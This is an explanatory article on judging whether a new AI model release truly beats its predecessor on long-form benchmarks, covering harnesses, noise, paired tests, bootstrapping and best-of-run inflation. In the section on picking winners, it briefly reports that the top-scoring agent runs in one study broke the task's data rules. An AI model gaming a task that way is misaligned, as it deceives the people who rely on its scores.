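# Measuring progress between frontier AI model releases on long-form task benchmarks

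## What a long-form benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring the results. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with nearly every release. A release is a model version that its developer makes available under a new name or number. Benchmarks used to consist mostly of short questions with known answers, but the strongest models now do so well on many of those that attention has moved to long-form tasks. The result of a long-form task is a long text, a finished work product, or the outcome of many steps that depend on one another.

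Most people look up these scores to find out whether a newer model is better than an older one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. On the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard of professional tasks from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 scores 1767 and Fable 5.2 scores 1830. These are Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. On the conventional Elo scale, a 63-point lead amounts to winning about 59 of every 100 direct comparisons. That lead may come from the model itself, luck, the software around the model, the grader, or a change in the test.

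### Three families of long-form benchmark

Some benchmarks require the model to write a long text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions market scans as an assignment for AI research agents, in which the model searches for material, reads it and writes a report on who sells what in a market. *LifeSearch* (2026) grades research reports of this sort with rubrics, which are lists of criteria. Experts wrote its 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, about 20 for each report. For a market scan, one criterion might require the correct sales figure for a given year, within a stated margin. *LongWeave* (2025) tests long writing more generally, with a required length for each text and outputs of up to 8,000 words.

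Other benchmarks require the model to produce the kind of file an employee would give a client or boss. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks that professionals from 44 occupations based on their own work. OpenAI, which employs the researchers, made 220 of the tasks public. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, the model acts as the audio technician for a touring band and produces a one-page stage plot as a PDF. The plot must show five musicians with their microphones, amplifiers and wedges (floor loudspeakers that let musicians hear themselves), plus two numbered lists that match every input and output to its place on the stage. *BankerToolBench* (2026) requires spreadsheets and slides for investment banking, and its rubrics average 150 criteria per task.

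Other benchmarks use long software and research jobs. In Terminal-Bench, an agent (a model that repeatedly issues commands and reads the results) has to complete technical jobs such as building a Linux kernel from source code. Automatic tests check the result, and no one reads it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a job in version 4.0 counts only if every test passes. A sister benchmark applies the same method to 70 research workflows, from the life sciences to the earth sciences, and Artificial Analysis lets agents take up to 1,000 steps on each.

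### From model to score

The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a benchmark score as a function of the model, settings, harness and scoring. On this view, Fable 5.2's score of 1830 depends on all four.

The chain starts with a snapshot, a fixed, dated copy of a model. A model's public name can point to different snapshots at different times, and the copy a tester received before launch may differ from the one customers get. On the same leaderboard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its highest effort setting is rated exactly 1600, because Artificial Analysis uses it to fix the scale. A copy listed as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (the suffix looks like a date, and the entry dates from October) is rated 1746 at the same setting. That 146-point gap is more than twice the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, even though the version number didn't change.

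A score also depends on the model's settings. The most consequential is usually reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Fable 5.2 scored 1830 at the "max" setting but 1753 one level lower, at "xhigh", which is below the older Fable 5.1 at max. The same two models can therefore show an improvement or a decline, depending on the effort levels compared. Other settings differ between models by design, because Artificial Analysis uses each developer's recommended temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and allows each reasoning model the longest output its developer permits.

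The model then needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and decides when to stop. The testing firm wrote the harness used here, Stirrup, and uses it for every model on the leaderboard. Stirrup provides six tools, including web search and a way to run commands, and allows 250 turns. When the conversation fills more than 70% of the text the model can take in at once, Stirrup has the model summarize its progress and then clears the earlier turns. The harness affects the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, reports that changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 15 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects that scores are nonetheless published under the model's name alone.

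NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, allows testers either to hold prompts and settings constant or to adapt them to get the best performance from each model, depending on what they want to learn. Using the same harness for every release keeps the comparison clean but may understate the ability of a model trained to work in a different one.

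The harness runs inside an environment, in this case a fresh isolated computer for each task, with the task's files and several hundred software packages at fixed versions. Commands stop after ten minutes. Limits like this can change a score more than a new release does. Lambert reports in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.2 gained between 6 and 15 points when testers reran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with time limits three to five times longer.

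Submission rules also affect an agent's score. On a separate benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis treats a document with a slightly wrong filename as missing. Harvey, the legal AI company that created the tasks, is more lenient, so a model can score differently on the same tasks depending on whose rules apply.

A judge, the person or model that grades the output, then compares two submissions for the same task without knowing which models made them. For GDPval-AA, the judge is a language model drawn from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GDPval uses the same tasks, but its judges were human professionals who compared each model's work with a human expert's. A GDPval score is therefore a win rate against people, while a GDPval-AA score is a rating against other models. NAAIMES says that anyone comparing versions should always use the same criteria,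 rubrics and graders.

The last step, aggregation, turns many judgments into one number. Each model gets one run, meaning one complete attempt under fixed settings, at each of the 220 tasks. A statistical fit then converts the wins and losses into ratings. GDPval-AA v2.1 changed only this fit and the anchor from v2, and Artificial Analysis notes that scores shifted while the order of the models stayed largely the same. A v2 rating for an old model is therefore not directly comparable with a v2.1 rating for a new one.

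The choice of summary can matter even more on pass-or-fail benchmarks. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. In three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could announce any of these figures for the same agent.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, concludes that a score can be interpreted only alongside the configuration that produced it. It says reports should include at least the model version, harness, tool permissions, retry and timeout rules, and execution environment, plus token usage and a record of the run where possible. Few launch announcements come close to including all of this.

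### Why long tasks are harder to measure

Short-question benchmarks depend on a similar chain, but they have many more items. A knowledge test in the same firm's collection has 3,000 questions, while Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. Each of those tasks is worth about 1.5 points, so a two-point gain can come from just one or two of them.

Adding tasks or running the existing ones more often is expensive. In the original GDPval experiment, each model attempted every public task three times and three professionals graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that one comparison took over an hour on average. Using language models as judges reduces the expense, but the runs themselves remain expensive. Lambert cites an estimate of more than $100,000 for an in-depth run of a modern suite of agent benchmarks. This is why GDPval-AA runs each task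 only once. A single run is weak evidence about any one task, because the same model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. This run-to-run noise, the variation in score when the same system repeats the same tasks, affects every result in this field.

Long tasks also magnify small differences. The stage plot has to show the front of the stage at the bottom of the page, so "stage right", the performers' right, falls on the left of the drawing. The instructions also require numbering the wedges from stage right, so an agent that misreads the orientation at the start will draw the whole band in mirror image and number the wedges from the wrong end, spoiling most of the page. If a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it finishes the job 67% of the time with 98% reliability per step and 82% of the time with 99%. A slight improvement in the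 model, a tool or the prompt can therefore raise the score a lot.

Finally, most long-form tasks have no single right answer, and two good market scans can have little text in common. Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals judging the same work in their own field agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The outputs are also long, so a judge has to assess organization, consistency between distant sections, and coverage. The test cases in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) average more than 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against fewer than 500 in typical earlier tests of language-model judges. Rubrics reduce some of these difficulties by breaking quality into small checkable pieces, but NAAIMES warns that automatic grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score, which may be a proxy for the quality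 the benchmark is meant to measure.

Software tasks with tests avoid much of this trouble, but not all of it. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench that found tasks where the tests expected a script at a particular location that wasn't in the instructions, so a competent agent could follow the instructions and still fail.

### What a higher score can support

The most modest conclusion from Fable 5.2's rating of 1830 and Fable 5.1's 1767 is that the newer model did better on these 220 tasks, in this harness, at this effort level, according to these judges. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* uses the term "benchmark accuracy" for performance on exactly the questions in a test. Artificial Analysis gives a margin of 27 points for Fable 5.2 and 18 for Fable 5.1, so the ranges don't overlap and the conclusion looks sound at max effort. At xhigh, the ratings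 are only 12 points apart and the ranges overlap heavily, so these results give little evidence of an improvement at that level.

A broader conclusion would be that Fable 5.2 is better at tasks of this kind, including those not in the test. NIST calls accuracy on this wider population of tasks "generalized accuracy", and it carries more uncertainty because the benchmark tasks are only a sample. Two models can differ clearly on the questions in a benchmark while the evidence for a difference on the wider population is inconclusive. The sample is smaller for narrower populations. The 220 public GDPval tasks include five per occupation, so a claim that the new model is better at the work of audio technicians would rest on five tasks, one of them the stage plot.

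Buyers and policymakers usually want to know whether the new model is better at the work itself. Whether a benchmark can show this depends on its construct validity (whether it measures the ability it claims to measure) and its external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones). Adding more tasks and runs does not settle either question. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out work that relies on extensive unwritten know-how, proprietary software or talking to other people, and that each prompt supplies the full context upfront. The stage-plot prompt, for example, gives the position of every amplifier and the direction in which to number the wedges, which a technician on tour would have to find out. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find the data and how to format the result,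 GPT-5's performance fell, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

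## How large a gain must be before it can be told from chance

Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 is based on one attempt by each model at each of 220 tasks. Both ratings would change if Artificial Analysis reran the models or used 220 different tasks. A gain is evidence of a better model only if it is larger than the changes chance usually produces. For pass-or-fail benchmarks, estimating the size of those changes requires little more than the score and the number of tasks.

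### Two sources of chance

Suppose two agents each score 50% on a benchmark. One always passes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance of passing each task. Rerunning the benchmark never changes the first agent's score, but a different set of tasks might, because it could include more that the agent can do. The second agent's score varies from run to run, but the choice of tasks doesn't affect its expected score.

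Real agents fall somewhere between the two. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the effects with a standard identity, the law of total variance. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If A is a model's result on one attempt at one task, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

Var[A] = (variance, across tasks, of the model's average result on each task) + (average, across tasks, of the variance between repeated attempts)

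The first term produces task-sampling noise and the second produces run-to-run noise, which Wang calls data noise and prediction noise. For pass-or-fail scoring, the two terms always add up to p(1−p), where p is the overall pass rate. The total is 0.25 for both agents above, but it comes entirely from the tasks for one and entirely from the runs for the other.

With N tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the benchmark score is

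Var[score] = (task variance + run variance / K) / N

Adding tasks reduces both task variance and run variance, but repeating runs on the same tasks reduces only run variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a benchmark on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one run per question, task variance is 1/12 and run variance is 1/6. A second run per question cuts the total variance by a third and six runs cut it by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

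Repeated runs can help much less in practice. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so there was little variation between runs to average away. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bars on the median model's score by 14% and on the most erratic model's score by 23%.

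Setting the temperature to zero removes run variance, but Miller advises against it because task variance can rise by the same amount. In a true-or-false version of the example above, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so run variance vanishes, task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total doesn't change. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from run-to-run variation at a temperature of 0.8 and from task sampling at 0.2, with about the same total.

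### Standard error and paired comparison

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, and it equals the square root of the score's variance. A model that passes half of 66 tasks in a single run has a standard error of √(0.25/66), or 6.2 points. If a second model scores about the same on a different set of 66 tasks, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap between the two scores is 8.7 points.

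Giving both models the same tasks allows a paired comparison, which looks at the difference on each task:

Var[A−B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2Cov[A,B]

Cov[A,B], the covariance, measures how far the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. When the same tasks are hard for both, the shared difficulty cancels out of the difference in their scores, and a gain is easier to tell from chance. Similarly, a student's 60% against a friend's 50% is stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both took the same exam.

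When tasks are scored pass or fail, only the tasks on which two models disagree help show which model is better. If a new model passes 40 of 66 tasks and its predecessor passes 33, the gain is almost 11 points. If the new model alone passed 12 tasks and the old one alone passed 5, the sign test divides the lead of 7 by the square root of the 17 disagreements, which gives 1.7 standard errors. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, which two equally good models would exceed only 5% of the time, so this gain is not significant. If the new model had instead passed everything the old one did plus seven more, the same 11-point gain would be 7/√7, or 2.6 standard errors, and would be significant. Launch announcements rarely include the task-by-task results needed to distinguish these cases.

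Wang compared every pair of models with similar scores on several benchmarks, including leaderboard results from SWE-bench Verified, and found that their disagreements are predictable. With one attempt per task,

SE[A−B] ≈ √(p(1−p)/N)

This is the standard error of one model's score alone. Pairing therefore removes about half the variance of the gap. Wang attributes this to most tasks being either easy or nearly impossible for models of a given strength, and to both models facing the same task difficulties. At p = 0.5, the rule implies that two models disagree on about a quarter of the tasks, which is 16 or 17 out of 66, as in the example with 12 and 5.

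| Tasks | Standard error of the gain | Measured gain needed at the 95% level | True gain needed for an 80% chance of reaching that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 6.2 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| 220 | 3.4 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 4 points | 6 points |

These figures are for models that pass about half the tasks. The threshold falls as scores move away from 50%, to about 7 points at 90% on 66 tasks. The figures in the last column are larger because a measured gain is equally likely to be above or below the true gain, so a real 12-point improvement on 66 tasks would miss the 12-point threshold half the time. A test's chance of detecting a real difference of a given size is called its statistical power, and the usual target is 80%.

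The rule lets readers check other people's claims from two published numbers, but it has exceptions. Wang found outliers on SWE-bench Verified from a system that used a fixed filter instead of a fresh attempt, and the rule also fails on multiple-choice tests where models are close to guessing. The 1.96 bar also assumes that errors follow a normal curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars built on this assumption are usually much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. In the example with 12 and 5, the normal curve gives a 9% chance of a split at least that lopsided between equal models, while an exact coin-flip calculation gives 14%.

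### Whether repeating the runs is worth it

Wang recommends averaging over many attempts. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repetition helps little, because their finding applies to one model's score, which includes all the variation in difficulty between problems. In a paired comparison, where two similar models take the same tasks, most of that variation cancels and most of the remaining noise is between runs. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a model scoring around 50% needs a lead of 12 points in an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

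The benefit of pairing depends on how alike the models are. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and the paired task-sampling noise was about a sixth of the run-to-run noise. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Consecutive releases from one developer may be nearly as alike as these two runs, or they may come from completely separate training runs.

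Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, saw both effects in one experiment with eight models and 105 mathematics problems. Going from one run to three shrank the standard errors by only about 5%. Yet 10 of 12 single-run leaderboards put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three-run majority, and a second run removed most of these reversals. (Three runs are a shaky standard of truth, so the exact counts matter less than the contrast.)

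Repeating runs can't substitute for adding tasks. Even with five runs of each problem and a paired analysis, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard. In their data, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and an expert-written long-form task can easily cost that much.

### How many runs a given gain needs

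Suppose σ is the standard deviation of a model's benchmark score from one complete run to the next, and each model gets n runs. The average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two models' averages has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of σ√(2/n).

To count as real at the 95% level, the measured gap must exceed z₁ = 1.96 standard errors. Measured gaps scatter around the true gain, δ. For 80% of them to clear the bar, δ must sit a further z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above it:

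δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/δ²

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use this formula with σ = 1.5 points, the middle value they measured for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 2 runs of each model, a 2-point gain takes 9, and a 1-point gain takes 36, because halving the gain quadruples the runs. The number of runs also depends heavily on σ. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 8 runs for the agent whose scores varied least (σ = 0.7 points) and 51 for the one whose scores varied most (σ = 1.8 points). The formula assumes σ is known, so a team that has estimated it from three or four runs should allow for some extra runs.

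This analysis can show only whether a model is better on these 500 tasks, because the σ in the formula comes from repeated runs of the same tasks.

For a claim about similar tasks outside the benchmark, Miller's formula gives the number of tasks needed:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + s_A²/K_A + s_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between the two models. The s² terms are each model's variance between runs of the same task, and the K terms are the numbers of runs per task. With ω² at 1/9 and no run variance, detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 independent tasks. With the same ω², 198 tasks, and a run variance of 1/6 for each model, going from one run per task to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. Infinitely many runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

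### The chance of ranking two models wrongly

Many comparisons consist of one run of each model, and the higher score wins. The gap between two single runs has an average of δ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance that it comes out negative, so that the weaker model appears to be ahead, is

Φ(−δ/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. With σ at 1.5 points, a model that is truly 1 point better loses the comparison 32% of the time. A 2-point advantage loses 17% of the time and a 3-point advantage 8%. Replacing σ with σ/√n gives the figure for n runs each. With three runs of each model, the 2-point advantage loses about 5% of the time.

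*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) provides real data to check the formula against. Three coding agents worked to improve a program that predicts flight delays, using either GLM-5.3 or the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, with 52 runs of each combination of agent and model. The larger model's average lead was 0.87 of a run-to-run standard deviation. For a lead of that size, the formula predicts that comparing single runs will rank the models wrongly 27% of the time, and the smaller model came out ahead in 28% of such comparisons. Across all the runs, the lead was seven standard errors from zero, so its existence was not in doubt.

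### Related tasks and the bootstrap

The formulas so far treat every task as an independent draw. Many benchmarks instead contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one software project. If a model is good at one task in a group, it is probably good at the others, so each extra task in the group adds less information than an unrelated one. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. It nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats the same 250 problems in several languages.

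GDPval has five tasks per occupation, and the gap between two models may be correlated across tasks in the same occupation. For groups of equal size m, this correlation multiplies the variance of the average gap by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ were 0.25, the variance would double, and the 220 tasks would measure the gap only as precisely as 110 independent tasks.

Repeated runs of a task also form a group, so five runs of 99 problems are not 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that treating them as independent made the error bars about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those same 99 problems.

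The bootstrap deals with these complications without a new formula for each. It uses the tasks in hand as a stand-in for the wider population:

1. Draw N tasks at random from the benchmark's N tasks, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, keep all runs of both models, and recompute the gap between them.
3. Repeat several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps is the 95% interval.

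If the bootstrap interval for the gain includes zero, chance could explain the gain. When tasks are grouped, the bootstrap resamples whole groups. Wang shows that on simple pass-or-fail data, the bootstrap, the sign test and the paired variance formula give practically the same answer. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases.

The choice of resampling method affects the confidence intervals. The job site Indeed showed this on its engineering blog by simulating a classifier with a true accuracy of 70%, run five times on each of 200 inputs. Resampling the inputs while keeping each input's five runs together produced intervals that contained the true value the intended 95% of the time. Resampling the runs as well made the intervals about 30% wider than necessary. Taking the majority answer of the five runs produced intervals that never contained 70%, because a majority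 vote is more accurate than the single attempt whose accuracy was being estimated.

A bootstrap can't account for kinds of task that the benchmark lacks, but it does reveal when a result depends on one task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single-run comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300. Many bootstrap samples would omit that task, which would shrink the lead.

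### Picking the winner inflates the gain

A significance test for one pair of models assumes that someone chose the pair before seeing the scores, but the pair in an announcement is often chosen afterward. If a developer compares two equally good models on ten unrelated benchmarks at the 95% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a false difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, this raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81, or from about 4.4 points to 6.3 on a 500-task benchmark. Leaderboards add another problem because people check them continually. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) offers a method that keeps all statements about rank correct at once, with a chosen probability, however often people check.

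The top score on a leaderboard is also too high on average, because the model in first place is likely to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this "winner's curse" for 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified. They drew smaller samples of the 500 tasks, re-ranked the systems each time, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling to 500 tasks, they estimated that the scores of the two leaders, tied at 79.2%, were inflated by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

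Grouping the tasks by software project hardly changed the estimate. On a 50-task benchmark, the inflation reached 3.9 points. Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking systems on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.4 points to 0.7, but it can overcorrect when the leading models' true scores differ by about as much as the noise. The inflation matters most for claims to a new record. A planned comparison of one release with its predecessor avoids it, unless the predecessor was chosen because it held the record. The predecessor's old score is then probably inflated, which makes the new model's gain look too small.

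Developers can also raise a score by reporting only their best run. On average, the best of five runs with the same setup scores 1.16σ above the mean, and the best of ten scores 1.54σ above it. If σ is 1.5 points, reporting the best of five adds 1.7 points on average without any change to the model. That would account for most of a 2-point gain over a predecessor whose score came from a single run.

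Choosing the best of several attempts is legitimate when the choice uses only information a user would also have. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best of three attempts based on one set of flights, then scored it on a million flights the agents had never seen. The median result improved by about three quarters of a run-to-run standard deviation. They also found that selection favors cheating. The seven highest scores in 312 runs all came from runs that broke the task's data rules, so they discarded such runs before choosing.

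Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts passes the benchmark's hidden tests is more doubtful, because users don't have those tests. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% when any of five attempts counted. If one release were scored the first way and the next the second way, there would appear to be an 18.5-point gain even if the models were identical.

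### Where the formulas stop working

Wang's data come only from right-or-wrong tests, and most long-form writing and professional benchmarks don't score that way. When a rubric gives partial credit, p(1−p) is the largest value the variance of a task's score could take, so the calculated error is usually too big. Using the actual spread of scores fixes this. Treating every rubric criterion as a separate task makes the calculated error too small, and by a much wider margin. LifeSearch's thousands of criteria cover only about 200 reports, and one bad report can fail most of its criteria together.

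Grading adds a third source of chance, since a judge may score the same output differently on a second reading. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) handles this by resampling the judge's runs along with the prompts. Resampling captures only a judge's inconsistency, so if a judge consistently prefers longer reports, every sample will contain that preference and the interval can be narrow around the wrong answer.

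The formulas fit Elo ratings even less well. Each rating depends on all the models being compared, so it can shift when others join. If a leaderboard compares the same output with those of ten opponents, the extra judgments reduce noise from the judge but not the risk that the model had a bad run on that task.

The sign test gives a rough threshold for two models that meet once on each of 220 tasks, with no ties. One model needs about 125 wins to 95 to reach significance at the 95% level, a lead of about 46 Elo points. Fable 5.2's 63-point lead at max effort would pass, but its 12-point deficit at xhigh would not. A rating that pools results against many opponents can be more precise.

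Artificial Analysis's margins for the two models at max effort, 27 and 18 points, combine to about 32 if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since both models attempted the same tasks. Wang objects to per-model error bars in general for this reason, arguing that the difference between two similar models may be very steady even when each one's difference from a shared reference is very noisy. Resampling the tasks, refitting every rating each time, and recording the gap between the two releases directly avoids this problem.

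## What happens when the same model is run many times

The formulas for sample size need a value for σ, the run-to-run standard deviation, which testers can only get by repeating the same run and measuring the spread. Bjarnason and colleagues did this with three open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, a coding-tuned version of it called DeepSWE-preview, and the larger Devstral-2. They combined each model with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 bug fixes of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

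The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the simpler harness, averaged 31.4%, with runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. These ranges overstate the usual difference between two runs, because a range tends to widen with more runs. When σ is 1.5 points, the middle value in the study, two runs of the same agent differ by 1.7 points on average. They differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 6 points or more about once in 200 comparisons.

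The study covers one kind of work, and its best agent solved less than two thirds of the tasks. The strongest models solve more of them, which leaves less room for variation, so their σ on this benchmark may be smaller.

### Why temperature 0 does not make a model repeatable

At temperature 0, a model always picks the highest-scoring next token, so in theory the same prompt produces the same text every time. Half of the 60,000 attempts used temperature 0, but their scores varied at least as much as those of the other half. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 for four of the six pairings of model and harness and the same for the other two. At that temperature, Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2% in R2E-Gym, the more elaborate harness.

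A commercial model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, because of how computers add. They round after every step, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change how the chip groups its additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines this problem, and Willison's blog post *11th September 2025* quotes its main conclusion, that the load on the server, and therefore the batch size, varies unpredictably. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied as the most likely next token, and the model then continues from a different text.

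*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a small test in which the same prompt was run through Qwen3-8B, a small model, at temperature 0, alone and in batches of several sizes. In a batch of 8, the output first differed from the solo output at the 58th token, while the batches of 32 and 128 reproduced it exactly. A test on one prompt shows that batch size can change the output, but not how often it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy at temperature 0 varied between them, more so for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The variation almost vanished when the chips used more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

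Engineers can also make the server's arithmetic independent of the batch, but this slows the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. Even then, a research agent can get different material from the web. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query sent twice at nearly the same moment, and that the results differed more when the queries were a week apart.

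Temperature 0 can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable results may therefore lower the score without making it more repeatable.

### How a different word leads to a different result

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the records of repeated attempts token by token to find where they first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at the normal temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Attempts generally diverged within the first 1% of the record.

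One example is a request to change how Django, a Python web framework, steps through pages of results. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model wrote that it would search for the relevant class in the first attempt, and that it would check the source code in the second. In the first attempt, it then searched a single file whose location it had assumed and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place, and passed.

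An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so a difference in wording can lead to a different plan. However, almost all pairs of attempts diverge early, including many in which both succeed, so the example doesn't show that early differences usually decide the result.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks in real business software, contains a more extreme example. One model attempted the same task three times, starting from an identical copy of the software each time, and its scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. By contrast, the model Doubao scored 0.10 all three times on an expense-reimbursement task.

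### Passing once and passing every time

Two measures describe how much an agent's success depends on luck. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose a tester has run each task m times and the agent passed a given task c times. Then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

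where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If an agent passed a task in 6 of 10 runs, two runs drawn at random include at least one pass 87% of the time and two passes 33% of the time. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary score.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym scores 34.4% on a single attempt. It solves 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so its results are mixed on about 37% of the tasks. Devstral-2 in nano-agent scores 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so its results are mixed on about 27%. The largest gain from one attempt to the best of five was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

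These figures also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

A new release can raise an ordinary score by solving tasks its predecessor never solved, or by succeeding more often on tasks its predecessor solved only sometimes. Someone who delegates a job once and can't check the result benefits most from steadier success, which pass^k measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers 24 months of model releases and finds that overall reliability improved only slightly, even though capability rose. Larger models were often less consistent from run to run than smaller ones.

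### Which models vary most

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a study of research agents, hypothesizes that runs differ most on tasks at the edge of what the model can do. On much easier tasks, every run would find the best solution, and on much harder ones, every run would fail in the same way.

Repeated runs in *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, fit this hypothesis. Its two leading agents, built on GPT and Claude, solved about half the problems they repeated. The variance between their three attempts at a problem averaged 0.125, compared with 0.054 for the weaker agents built on DeepSeek and Gemini. The comparison is rough because the leading agents repeated fewer problems and the testers moved some runs to a different provider when their credit ran out. If the pattern holds, a new release's score will be unusually noisy on a benchmark hard enough to challenge it.

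Strong models can score very consistently on easier tests. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks. The model earned full credit on 42 tasks in every run and never did on six, so its success varied between runs on only two.

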